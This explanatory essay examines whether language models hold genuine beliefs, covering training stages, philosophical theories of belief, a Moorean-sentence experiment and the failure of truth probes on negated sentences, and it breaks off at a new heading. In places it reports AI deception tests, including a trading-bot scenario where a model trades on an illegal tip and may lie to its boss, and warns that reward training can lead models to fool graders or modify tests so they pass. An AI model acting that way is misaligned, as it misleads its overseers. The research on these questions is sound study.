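# Criteria and tests for genuine belief in language models

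## What would show that a language model believes something

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. If a user asks one of them whether water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, the answer will almost certainly be yes, probably with the correct explanation that air pressure falls with height. It is much less clear whether the model believes this answer. Philosophers and machine-learning researchers have proposed standards for deciding this, and in recent years they have run experiments that apply them.

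According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), philosophers use "belief" for the attitude people have whenever they take something to be the case, even something as ordinary as a coffee mug being on the desk. Research on language models needs a slightly fuller notion, in which a belief also guides reasoning and action and changes with evidence. Whether models have such beliefs is an open question, and people disagree about it partly because of how developers make the models.

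### How a language model is trained and run

A language model takes in and produces tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Suppose the text so far is "On a mountain, water boils at a". The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of computing steps called layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the list for "boils" comes to include information about "water" and "mountain". A small neural network then transforms each list separately. After the last layer, the model uses the last token's list to compute a probability for every possible next token. "Lower" should get a high probability and "banana" almost none. The program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation on the longer text.

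Experiments on belief often involve three parts of this process. The weights are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. After training, they stay fixed and are the same for every user. The activations are temporary numbers that the model computes while it processes a particular text. The context is the text available to the model, including a developer's instructions, the user's question, any documents, and whatever the model has already produced. A conversation changes the context, and therefore the activations, but not the weights.

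Developers set the weights in two stages. In the first, pre-training, they feed the model the beginning of an existing text, compare its prediction with the actual next token, and adjust the weights to make that token more probable. For example, given the first sentence of *Anna Karenina* up to "unhappy in its own", the adjustment makes "way" more probable. Repeating this enough times on a large enough body of text produces a base model, which is very good at continuing documents but has no particular tendency to help anyone. It may follow a question with an answer, or with more questions if the text looks like an exam paper.

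The second stage, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains that developers format the input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", have the model write the Assistant's turns, and adjust the weights so that it writes them the way they want. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes three kinds of method. Supervised fine-tuning trains on examples and teaches the form of a good answer. Preference tuning rewards answers that score well with a model trained to judge them, usually in place of human raters. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses a program to check answers. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes an open model trained with this last method. Its developers checked its mathematical answers against known solutions and ran its code against test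 cases. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 describes using reinforcement learning to make models produce a long chain of thought, or working text, before they answer.

Only some of a language model's training rewards truth. Pre-training rewards the probable continuation, true or false, and preference tuning rewards what the judge likes. Verifiable rewards favor correct answers, but only on questions a program can check. A trained model could therefore be usually right about boiling points for several different reasons.

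### The everyday picture of belief

Most philosophers explain what a belief is by what it does. They usually compare it to a hard drive, which can be plastic or steel, magnetic or optical, but is a hard drive because of the job it performs in a computer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the typical causes and effects of a belief. Perception and reasoning produce it. It combines with a desire to produce an intention, and in someone willing to talk it leads to an assertion. A believer also tends to accept what follows from the belief, rely on it in plans, and show surprise if it turns out false.

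A hiker who believes that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain says so if a friend asks. She infers that potatoes will cook more slowly at the hut, and because she wants soft potatoes, she starts dinner early. If a thermometer showed her water boiling hotter there than at home, she would be surprised, and after ruling out a broken thermometer, she would start to doubt the claim.

Two schools interpret this picture differently. Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor hold that the hiker must have something in her head that represents the fact and plays this role. Interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson hold that the pattern of behavior is enough. If we can predict a system's behavior well by treating it as a rational agent with certain beliefs and desires, then it has them. Interpretationists therefore attribute beliefs and desires together. Robert Stalnaker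 defined believing a claim as being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the claim, along with one's other beliefs, were true.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) reduce the dispute to whether language models have internal representations of the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act. Nearly every theory of belief requires some mixture of the two. Goldstein and Levinstein are fairly confident that the models have such representations, but they leave the question about dispositions open. Coding agents now break a task into steps, run tests and revise the plan when a step fails, which looks a lot like acting on beliefs about the code. But the goals come from the user's prompt, a new session typically starts without any memory of the last, and slightly rewording a prompt can change what the model does.

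### Six standards

The everyday picture yields six standards, which the mountain example can make concrete.

- Truth-directedness. Whether the model affirms the claim should depend on whether the claim is true, so a model that affirmed just as readily that water boils at a *higher* temperature on a mountain would fail. (Philosophers dispute whether belief must aim at truth in some stronger sense.)
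- Coherence. The model should not also affirm that water boils at the same temperature everywhere, and it should give the same verdict when the question asks about the valley instead of the summit. If its attitudes come as degrees of belief, numbers between 0 and 1, then the numbers for the claim and for its negation should add up to 1.
- Integration. The claim should connect with related facts, such as the slow potatoes and the point of carrying a pressure cooker. A change in the claim should carry over to them.
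- Use. If someone asks for a dinner plan at a high camp and never mentions boiling, the plan should still allow more time for the potatoes.
- Robustness. A user who keeps repeating "you're wrong" has given no reason, and the claim should survive.
- Responsiveness to evidence. A series of careful thermometer readings against the claim should weaken it, and a longer series should weaken it more.

A test of robustness and responsiveness has to vary how good the reasons given to the model are. If it measures only whether the model changes its answer, the two criteria conflict, because a model can seem robust by never changing its answer or responsive by always changing it. Other lists use different criteria. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), for example, proposes accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

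### Three ways to get the right answer without believing it

A model can pass a badly designed test for any of the six criteria without meeting the criterion. Three rival explanations account for most of these false passes, and a test is useful only to the extent that it can rule them out.

The most familiar rival explanation is that the model repeats its training text. The sentence about water on mountains appears many times in textbooks and cookbooks, so the weights may simply store it. Emily Bender and colleagues named the general suspicion in 2021 when they called language models "stochastic parrots". Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the physics may be the most efficient way to predict the next word of a physics textbook, and they point to small models that researchers could study closely. One, which learned a form of clock arithmetic, first got every training example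 right but failed on new ones. With much more training, it acquired a general method and lost the memorized answers. This is good evidence that prediction training *can* lead to more than storage, but it does not show that any particular answer about mountains came from more than storage. To test that, a tester needs questions whose answers appear in no text, such as one about boiling water on an invented planet with thin air. Even then, it is hard to be sure what the training text contained. Anthropic describes the data for Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a proprietary mix of public, private and machine-written material, which an outsider cannot search.

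A second possibility is that the model is following an instruction or playing a role. A model told to answer as someone who insists that mountains make no difference to cooking will do so. Marks and colleagues argue that the ordinary helpful Assistant is also a character that the model learned to simulate, and that post-training mainly refines this character. They cite a case in which researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it then stated that the United States has 38 states. On the persona account, the training made it more likely that the Assistant was somebody living in the nineteenth century, which would also explain the state count.

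If that is right, an answer about boiling water might be evidence of the character's beliefs but reveal little about the model's. Marks and colleagues are comfortable attributing beliefs to the Assistant but wary of attributing them to the underlying network, and they say they are unsure how complete their account is. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) list the base model, a single running conversation, and the model while it inhabits a persona as possible believers. A test that mixes answers from several conversations and personas may find contradictions that don't occur within any one of them.

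The third rival explanation is reliance on surface features of the wording. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence that this concern is real. Haller and colleagues tested how well the activations of ten open models separate true statements from false ones, including after they added typos to the statements, negated them, rearranged them into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, or translated them into French and Spanish. Their score was the chance that a classifier ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. For one mid-sized Llama model and simple factual statements, the score started at 0.96 or more and fell as the wording moved away from ordinary text, even though they trained a new classifier on each kind of altered text. The score also fell on exam questions that the model answered correctly.

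How much this counts against belief is debatable. People also find sentences full of typos harder to read, and the models had between one and 70 billion weights, far fewer than current frontier models. But larger models within the Llama family resisted the disturbance no better than smaller ones, and may have done worse. At the least, asking about the mountain in one textbook phrasing is not enough to test for a belief about mountains.

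### Answers, activations and interventions

Evidence on all this comes in three kinds, and they differ in what they can exclude.

Answers are the easiest evidence to collect. They include everything the model outputs, including code it runs and plans it carries out. Interpretationists hold that a model believes something if it shows enough well-organized behavior of this kind. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether interpretationism is correct and ask only whether attributing a belief helps predict a model's outputs. Someone who thinks belief requires a certain kind of internal representation could accept all their predictions and still deny that the model believes anything.

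A single answer is weak evidence for or against belief. The usual way to elicit a person's honest degree of belief is to offer a bet, but Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a model cannot collect the winnings and may not care about money. Contradictory answers are also hard to interpret. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) gives the example of a model that reports an exploitable weakness in a piece of code and then, when asked about its evidence, reports that its analysis does not justify that conclusion. The two answers could reflect conflicting attitudes, but they could also be outputs of two different prompts with no lasting attitude behind either. Better evidence would be a pattern over continuing work in which each attitude changes with its own grounds while the other stays the same.

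The standard tool for examining a model's activations is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as truth, from the activations alone. Herrmann and Levinstein compare probing to telling from a brain scan whether a person accepts a sentence. In the best-known success, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Their probes could then identify whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%.

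Goldstein and Levinstein explain why that result is inconclusive. The activations may record only the list of moves, and the probe may have learned the rules of Othello and computed the board from those moves. Or the activations may encode the board without the model using it. Probes for truth may also be detecting a property other than truth, because in a test set of settled facts, the true statements are also the ones that are easy to verify online and accepted by most Westerners.

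Interventions provide part of the missing evidence. The experimenter changes something inside the model and checks whether the output changes as predicted. Li and colleagues edited the activations for particular squares, and the model's predicted moves shifted to suit the edited board, even where that made them illegal in the actual game. This shows that the model uses the information, though a later analysis suggested that it gets from board to move through thousands of narrow rules, which is less like reasoning than one might have hoped. Researchers can also test lasting changes to the weights. For example, they can fine-tune a model (train it further on chosen texts) to affirm that altitude has no effect on boiling, then check whether the cooking times in its dinner plans change too.

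### Necessary conditions or matters of degree

One can treat the six standards as necessary conditions, so that a state that fails any of them is not a belief. The philosopher Grace Helton argues this way about responsiveness. She holds that anyone who believes a claim is obliged to revise it in the face of strong counterevidence, and that nobody is obliged to do what they cannot do, so a state that cannot change is not a belief. This argument seems to rule out beliefs in language models, whose weights stay fixed after training. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that models adapt to what they find in the context. Thermometer readings in a prompt, for example, can change the activations and the answer. The reply works, but the changed state lasts only as long as the conversation, and the next user meets a model with the old disposition intact. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that, on this argument,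 models might have passing beliefs, which exist while a thought is active, but lack the standing beliefs that people keep while asleep.

Herrmann and Levinstein treat their requirements as matters of degree. The better a state meets them, the more useful it is to think of it as belief-like. Human belief can also be partial. A small child who has learned to say "Daddy is a doctor" without much idea of what doctors do only half believes it, in Stalnaker's phrase, and there is no particular age at which the child comes to believe it fully. The graded reading suits the experiments, since their results are nearly always percentages. Its weakness is that almost anything meets the requirements to some degree. Goldstein and Levinstein concede that a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of the conditions on representation to some extent, and their case depends on language models meeting them to a higher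 degree.

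## Whether belief must aim at truth, and whether a model's outputs do

Truth-directedness is the hardest of the six standards to apply to a language model, because philosophers disagree about what it requires and because pre-training rewards probable text whether or not it is true.

The idea that beliefs aim at truth comes from the English philosopher Bernard Williams. In his essay *Deciding to believe* (1973), he asked what belief is and whether anyone can believe something by choice. He set aside religious and moral convictions and considered plain factual beliefs, such as the belief that it is raining. According to *Believing Against the Evidence*, aiming at truth was the first of five features of belief that he discussed, and he offered the phrase only as a rough summary.

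Williams used the idea that belief aims at truth in an argument about the will. According to *Deciding to Believe Without Self-Deception*, David Hume had treated our inability to believe at will as an accident of human nature, like our inability to stop hiccups, but Williams thought it followed from what belief is. If you could make yourself believe that it is raining just by deciding to, you could do so whether or not it was raining, and you would know this. You could then hardly regard the result as your belief about the weather. *Acquiring Beliefs at Will* defends a claim close to the last step of this argument but rejects other premises as implausible.

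### Three readings of the aim

A belief has no intentions, so it cannot aim at truth as an archer does at a target. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief* reports that some philosophers still take the claim that belief aims at truth literally, as describing a purpose of the believer or a function of the belief. Others take it as a norm, and a third group denies that it is a substantial claim.

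A hiker walking to a mountain hut might treat "the hut is open" as true in four ways. She may believe it because she has phoned the warden. She may only suppose it, to work out how much food she would need. She may pretend it is open in a game with her son. Or she may talk herself into it because she is exhausted and cannot face walking further. David Velleman calls the attitude common to all four cases acceptance. An account of belief has to explain what distinguishes the first case from supposing and pretending, and how to classify the last.

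Velleman's *On the Aim of Belief* (2000) proposed that to believe a claim is to accept it with the aim of accepting it only if it is true. If this aim is a **goal**, the proposal fits the phone call, which the hiker made to find out whether the hut was open. Neither the supposition, which helps her plan, nor the soup, which is for her son's sake, has that goal. If she only wants comfort when she is exhausted, then on this reading she does not believe that the hut is open, however firmly she tells herself that it is. But people form most beliefs without any goal. If she had seen smoke rising from the chimney, she would have believed that the hut was open without trying to believe truly or to do anything else.

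Velleman had allowed for this by distinguishing two ways a person can have the aim, as *Truth as the Constitutive Aim of Belief* (2011), a Harvard course handout on his essay, explains. She may intend to accept only what is true, or, without any such intention, part of her mind may make her acceptance follow the truth because natural selection, training or both designed it to. In the second case, the aim is a **regulating mechanism**. Shah and Velleman (2005), in *Doxastic Deliberation*, describe this regulation as one in which evidence for a claim tends to produce the belief, more evidence strengthens it, and contrary evidence extinguishes it. If the hiker meets the warden coming down the path and he tells her that the hut burned down in spring, her belief should disappear. Her son's soup can continue, and so can the supposition, for as long as she has a use for it. In the wishful case,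 if the warden's news ends her conviction, she did believe that the hut was open and her exhaustion merely helped to produce the belief, but if no news could end it, it was closer to a fantasy.

By the standard in the **norm** reading, a belief is correct if and only if the claim is true. If the hut turns out to be closed, both the exhausted hiker and the hiker who saw smoke were mistaken, even though the second had good evidence. Nobody would say the boy was mistaken about the soup.

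Shah and Velleman think that the concept of belief includes both the mechanism and the norm. When the hiker deliberates about whether to believe that the hut is open, the question immediately becomes whether the hut *is* open, and she stops considering how pleasant the belief would be. Asking whether to suppose or imagine it does not have this effect. A mechanism that explained why only truth counts in deliberation would have to shut out every other influence, which would make wishful belief impossible. Shah and Velleman therefore accept a looser mechanism, which lets wishes influence belief, and use the norm to explain deliberation. Anyone who asks whether to *believe* something has already applied the standard of truth to it, but many beliefs form without anyone asking, and wishes can affect those.

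Shah and Velleman also hold that applying the norm of truth is partly a decision. In their example, a philosopher has long regarded a colleague as an adversary. This view has survived some chances to be refuted, but it also spurs him to work, so it could be a belief or a useful fantasy. Shah and Velleman think that no fact settles the matter, and that he has to decide whether to hold the view to the standard of truth. They suspect that psychologists who study "belief" are really studying acceptance regulated for truth, which is also the part of belief that an experiment on a language model can test.

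### Beliefs held for comfort, and other objections

The obvious counterexamples are beliefs that people hold because they are comforting or useful. Evolution or upbringing may have disposed people to overestimate their own popularity and to see predators that are not there. A mechanism that produces such beliefs does not seem to aim at truth. Velleman replied that a belief can have other influences as long as truth-seeking is one of them. People who overestimate their popularity, for example, usually do notice evidence against it eventually. This reply is convincing, but if regulation for truth can be this weak, passing a test for it shows correspondingly little.

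Another response is to deny that comforting convictions are beliefs. Tamar Gendler argues that self-deception is a kind of pretense. *Is Self-Deception Pretense?* objects that this cannot explain the voluntary actions that result from self-deception. A man who cancels a medical appointment because he has convinced himself that his cough is nothing serious seems to be doing more than pretending.

Sullivan-Bissett and Bortolotti argue in *Fictional Persuasion, Transparency, and the Aim of Belief* that beliefs acquired from fiction are a problem for anyone who holds that a state must aim at truth to be a belief. They draw on experiments in which readers picked up beliefs about the real world from stories, even when experimenters presented the stories as fiction and warned that they might contain falsehoods.

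Some states also follow the truth without being beliefs. The Harvard handout gives an example, credited to Rosen, in which a history teacher tells a student to imagine the Battle of Waterloo as accurately as possible. The student imagines only what she thinks happened, but imagining it is not believing it. The handout suggests on Velleman's behalf that she is forming mental pictures, not accepting anything. That reply is harder to give for a language model writing an accurate historical scene, because it produces only sentences.

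The norm also has critics. Sinhababu argues in *Distinguishing Belief and Imagination* that applying a standard of truth is neither necessary nor sufficient to separate believing from imagining, and that differences in how the two states function are enough. Papineau (2013) holds in *There Are No Norms of Belief* that when we ought to believe something, we ought to for general reasons such as moral or personal value. If either is right, an account of how belief aims at truth must rely mainly on the mechanism.

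Velleman argued against defining belief by its effects on action alone, without reference to truth, because imagining can move people to act in the same way. In his example, a child pretending to be an elephant swings her arm, which is her trunk, toward a chair that stands for a pail of water. He holds that she acts from inside the fiction, rather than working out what an elephant would do and then imitating it. Adults who imagine a bear on the table do not run away, which Velleman attributes to their belief that no bear is there. O'Brien (2005), in *Imagination and the motivational view of belief*, answers that imagining moves people to act only against a background of belief. The dispute is still open, and *Pretence, imagination and the motivation of (social and collective) action* (2026) finds that what motivates pretense is "still not sufficiently understood". If Velleman is right, a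 model's acting on a claim is not enough to show that it believes the claim, because a model playing a part may act on the claim too.

### Whether a text predictor can track the truth

Emily Bender and colleagues, who coined the phrase "stochastic parrots", and the computer scientist Murray Shanahan have argued that prediction training rules out belief. Shanahan's argument concerns what he calls the bare-bones model, whose only task is to predict which words follow which. Factual sentences have a special relation to truth for human readers, but they have no special status in this task. He concludes that no mechanism inside the model can be sensitive to whether a sentence is true, and that the model therefore lacks belief in the full sense, which requires a capacity to tell truth from falsehood. Shanahan accepts that a model contains knowledge, but only in the sense that an encyclopedia does.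 Saying that Wikipedia "knew" that Burundi was south of Rwanda would be a figure of speech.

Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann reply, in *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, that the argument wrongly infers the mechanism from the task. An investor may care only about her returns, but it would be silly to conclude that she has no beliefs about companies, since she needs those beliefs to make money. In the same way, a system that is good only at predicting words may do so well because it keeps track of what is true. In their later paper on standards for belief, Herrmann and Levinstein make the same point with evolution, which maximizes reproductive success but produced human beings who track the truth as a by-product, at least in some domains some of the time.

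The reply succeeds against Shanahan's inference. If a climber in a story boils potatoes for twenty minutes at a high camp and then bites into one, a model that has the physics right will predict a hard potato, even if no text in its training data describes the scene. But Levinstein and Herrmann establish only that a model *could* track the truth. They point to evolutionary models in which misperceiving a situation is advantageous, and to others in which learning about the environment brings no benefit, and they conclude that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question.

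The reply satisfies one of the three readings, the regulating mechanism, provided that the mechanism turns out to exist. It does not establish that a language model has truth as a goal. The investor does want to find out about companies, but she is a person and has wants, and whether a language model wants anything is as contested as whether it believes anything. The comparison with evolution avoids this problem because it does not require goals. The reply does not address the norm.

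The reply also applies only to states inside the model, not to its outputs. When a base model continues a pamphlet by someone who thinks the Earth is flat, the best prediction is a false sentence. The model might represent the Earth's shape correctly and use that representation elsewhere, but its output follows the pamphlet. Anyone who accepts the reply therefore has a reason to look for beliefs in the activations, as Herrmann and Levinstein do, with accuracy as one of their standards.

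Preference tuning, a form of post-training, shifts a model's outputs toward what raters approve of. This coincides with what is true only when the raters recognize the truth and prefer it to flattery.

Rewards for verifiably correct answers come much closer to what Velleman described, since he explicitly allowed that training might design the system that keeps acceptance in line with truth. If a program rewards a mathematical answer exactly when the answer is right, training favors whatever inside the model makes right answers more likely. But we need further evidence to show that this tendency carries over to questions no program can check, and a model may learn to satisfy the checker by other means. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, warn that this kind of training can lead models to seem convincing to the model that grades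 them, or to modify tests to make them pass.

Such training also holds the outputs to a standard of truth, but the developers apply that standard, not the model. An editor holds encyclopedia entries to the same standard, and no one concludes from this that the encyclopedia has beliefs.

### "The gate is closed, but I don't believe that"

Being graded by a standard is different from grasping it. In October 2026, Zheng, Cao and colleagues tested whether models grasp the connection between saying something and believing it (*Assertion and Belief*, 2026). They used a puzzle from the philosopher G. E. Moore, in which someone says, "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." This could be true, since it can rain without her believing it, and someone else could say the same about her without any oddity. But she cannot sensibly say it about herself, because in asserting that it is raining she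 represents herself as believing it, and then she denies believing it. The oddity disappears if she is only reading the first half off a sheet of paper, because reading aloud does not commit her to anything.

Zheng and colleagues put each of 200 everyday claims, such as "The side gate is closed," into a Moorean sentence ("..., but I don't believe that"), a harmless one ("..., but that's okay") and a contradiction ("..., but it isn't"). They told twelve models to imagine that a woman named Robin had sincerely said the sentence, and asked whether what she said made sense. The models were Claude Haiku 5.5 and eleven smaller open models from the Qwen, K2 and Gemma families, each tested with and without reasoning before the answer.

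Overall, the models accepted the harmless sentences most often, the Moorean ones less and the contradictions least, and people rank them in the same order. The only exception was Claude Haiku with reasoning. Rewording the Moorean sentences did not make any family of models accept them more often, so the models had not just memorized that particular wordings were bad.

The next test used the same sentence, but Robin now read the claim about the gate aloud instead of asserting it. Her teacher has asked each student in the class to read a line from a worksheet and add a comment. Robin's line says that the side gate is closed, and she says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." Acceptance of this Moorean sentence rose by 53 percentage points with reasoning and 40 without. The classroom setting alone does not explain the rise, because acceptance of the harmless sentences rose by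 only 6 and 15 points. For "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", which Robin says without reading it from the sheet, the changes were −4 and 10. Most of the models therefore distinguished asserting from reading aloud, which is a substantial result given that all the open models had at most 36 billion weights.

The second half of the study asked how they did it. A listener who understands why the sentence is odd should reason about what a speaker would say in various situations. In the framework that Zheng and colleagues used, this is a simple formula:

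P(situation | sentence) ∝ P(situation) × P(sentence | situation)

The last term is how likely the speaker is to say the sentence in a given situation. If Robin would never say it in some situation, that term and the product are both zero, so the listener should rule the situation out, however likely it was to begin with. The experimenters described twelve situations that differed in the facts, Robin's evidence, her belief and what she was doing. They asked each model how likely Robin was to say various sentences in each situation and, separately, how likely she was to be in each situation given that she had said a particular sentence.

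As speakers, most of the models followed a rule of asserting only what one believes. In one situation, Robin has checked a claim and found it true, but a feeling makes her believe the opposite, like someone on a glass skywalk who has read the safety report and still expects to fall. Nearly all the models had Robin assert what she believed, against her evidence, and most held that she would not say the Moorean sentence. Yet as listeners, when given the Moorean sentence, many of the same models judged that she might well be in this situation. Of all the situations that a model ruled out as a speaker, it wrongly allowed 2 to 34 percent as a listener without reasoning, depending on the model family, and 27 to 58 percent with reasoning.

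The written reasoning suggests that the models reached their verdicts by a different route. When the Moorean sentence appeared without context, the models cited a rule in 70 percent of the traces, either Moore's paradox by name or the principle that sincere assertion implies belief, and rejected the sentence. They did not work out in any trace what Robin could assert given her evidence and beliefs. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models learned the paradox "as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers". They acknowledge that written reasoning does not always match the computation behind an answer, but here it agrees with the mismatch in the ratings.

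Even a perfect score would not have shown that the models' own assertions express beliefs, because every question was about Robin. Liars understand the link between assertion and belief as well as honest people do, and they rely on it, since a lie works only if the listener takes the assertion as a sign of belief. People can also assert something they don't believe without lying. Shah and Velleman describe a nervous passenger who concludes by reasoning that her plane will not crash but still believes that it will. She could truthfully think, "The plane will be safe, but I don't believe it." Her judgment has not become a belief, and the only way to notice is to look at the rest of what she thinks and does. Whether a model's assertions express beliefs has to be checked in the same way.

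### Playing a part

That check is difficult to run because models so readily treat a description of a situation as a part to play. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind encountered this problem while looking for clear examples of models deceiving someone. Deception requires saying what one does not believe, so they first had to establish what the models believed. They suspected that many supposed lies by models were like an actor's lines, which can be false without deceiving anyone.

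Smith and colleagues take one example from MASK, a benchmark for honesty. The prompt casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. There has been an incident that nobody else knows about, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that it was, which MASK would score as dishonest. But the reply also described the agent snapping to attention with adrenaline coursing through his veins, which looks like fiction writing. When Smith and colleagues asked four Google models whether they would expect such prompts in real use, three rated most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real users. Smith and colleagues caution that the question itself may have led the models to detect how artificial the prompts were.

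In a second case, Smith and colleagues tried to get Gemini to lie about its identity by telling it in its instructions that it was Qwen, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The MASK characters almost always vanished when a user said that the role-play was over, but it was very hard to get Gemini to stop claiming to be Qwen. Gemini did not persist in this way when told to *pretend* to be Qwen, which counts against the suggestion that it was just following instructions stubbornly. Convincing evidence that it could not be Qwen sometimes made it stop. Smith and colleagues conclude that the prompt had probably changed what the model believed.

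The regulating-mechanism reading supports them. Pretense ends when the game does and can ignore the facts until then, as with the soup on the trail. The secret service agent behaved this way. The Qwen identity, however, persisted after the announcement that the game was over and, at least sometimes, changed in response to evidence, as a false belief would. The support is limited because the identity also changed in response to prompts that contained no evidence but resembled jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's training).

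Observers can usually tell whether a person or animal believes something or is only acting as if it does, because they have a good idea of what it wants. A dog that wants food and ignores a covered bowl probably does not believe there is food in it. Smith and colleagues point out that a language model's wants are as uncertain as its beliefs. In a plain conversation, a model also takes no actions apart from its words, so when it contradicts itself, nothing outside the conversation shows which statement it believes. Smith and colleagues expect agents that write software or use other tools to provide better evidence, because their actions can conflict with their words. But an agent's actions can also be part of a role. In one well-known test, a model acts as a trading bot named Alpha, trades on an illegal tip and then has a chance to lie to its boss about it. The model may make the trade as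 part of playing Alpha.

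## Truth probes that failed on negated sentences

Everything a model says and does may be part of a role it is playing. If the model also keeps track of what is true, that information might be detectable in its activations whatever the role. In 2022 and 2023, two groups of researchers built probes to look for it.

### Two ways to build a truth probe

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, reasoned that a model has to represent whether a sentence is true to predict what comes next. For example, a text that says "The sun orbits the Earth" is fairly likely to add that this is an old misconception, while one that says "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to move on to the other planets.

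The researchers trained their probe on 6,084 labeled sentences about six topics, roughly half of them true. They made the sentences for five topics from tables of facts. One true sentence gave hydrogen's atomic number as 1, and a false one gave it as 34, taken from another element's row. ChatGPT wrote the sentences for the sixth topic, well-known scientific facts, and people checked them. The researchers ran each sentence through a model with about seven billion weights and recorded the 4,096 activations of one layer at the end of the sentence. They then trained a small neural network to turn these activations into a probability that the sentence was true.

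Azaria and Mitchell trained the probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it could not succeed just by learning about the topic it was tested on. At the best layers, the probe's accuracy averaged 71% for Meta's OPT model and 83% for Llama 2. When they showed OPT a few labeled examples and asked it which sentences were true, its accuracy averaged only 54%. The probe also did more than pick out probable text. OPT gave "The Earth is flat" a probability thousands of times higher than "The world is round and rotates", but the probe gave the first sentence a 3% chance of being true and the second 62%.

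Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted a method that needed no labels, because people can't label answers that they don't know themselves. Their method, contrast-consistent search, starts from a yes-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" and makes two texts, one answering "Yes" and the other "No". Exactly one of them is true. The experimenters run both through the model. From the activations for each "Yes" text they subtract the average over all the "Yes" texts, and they do the same for "No", so that the probe can't just detect the last word. The probe then gives each text a probability of being true, and training adjusts the probe to make the following loss as small as possible:

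loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could make it zero by giving 0.5 to everything, so the second term penalizes uncertain answers. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 produce a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 produce a loss of 0.01. If the probe gives 0.9 to both answers, the loss is 1.45.

On ten sets of questions, this probe averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. In another test, Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy on that model did not fall. The result was encouraging for anyone hoping to separate what a model believes from what it outputs.

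### Adding the word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt both probes on a larger Llama model with 33 billion weights. The labeled probe classified 81–83% of ordinary scientific facts correctly, depending on the layer. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", its accuracy dropped to 37–41%, worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated sentences about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts only to 53–60%.

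A probe can do well on the first test and badly on the second if it ignores the word "not" and detects only whether the two things in a sentence go together. Paris and the French capital go together, for example, but penguins and flying do not.

| Sentence | Actually | Probe's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France. | true | true |
| Penguins can fly. | false | false |
| Paris is not the capital of France. | false | true |
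| Penguins cannot fly. | true | false |

A tester who used only the first two sentences would find no errors in this probe, but it gets both negated sentences wrong. The real probes erred in the same direction but less severely, scoring around 40% on negated facts.

Contrast-consistent search would have rejected the probe in the table, because its probabilities for the two Paris sentences add up to nearly 2. But when Levinstein and Herrmann used this method to train probes on simple sentences and their negations, the loss was close to zero while accuracy was only 50–57%. The last-layer probe gave affirmative sentences an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, although about half of each kind were true. It had learned to detect negation, even though subtracting the averages was supposed to remove that information.

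### Why coherence cannot pick out truth

Better training would not necessarily have fixed this. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that for any yes-or-no property of the questions, some probe tracks that property and has the lowest possible loss. Such a probe gives 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No" for every question with the property, and the reverse for every other question. Each pair adds up to 1 and its smaller number is 0, so the loss is zero.

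For the two claims about Paris and penguins, there are four such probes. One classifies every sentence correctly, one classifies every sentence incorrectly, one labels both affirmative sentences true, and one labels both negated sentences true. All four have the same loss. For *n* claims, there are 2ⁿ such probes.

The theorem establishes only that these probes exist, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments to see whether training would find them. They took movie reviews that a probe could normally sort into positive and negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the trained probes predicted the random word perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice, an expert on movie reviews whom everyone copies, and then gave her opinion of the review, again chosen at random. The probes learned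 Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. Farquhar and colleagues expect more sophisticated methods of this kind to have the same trouble distinguishing a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

Requiring more coherence helps only a little. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a probe could track whether a claim is "true and commonly believed" and still have probabilities that add up correctly, since the probability that a claim is both and the probability that it is false or not commonly believed always sum to 1. Checking the other probability axioms would rule out some properties, but in their view it would not come close to isolating truth. Coherence tests can therefore count against a candidate for belief, but they can't identify which property a probe has found.

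### Truth as a direction

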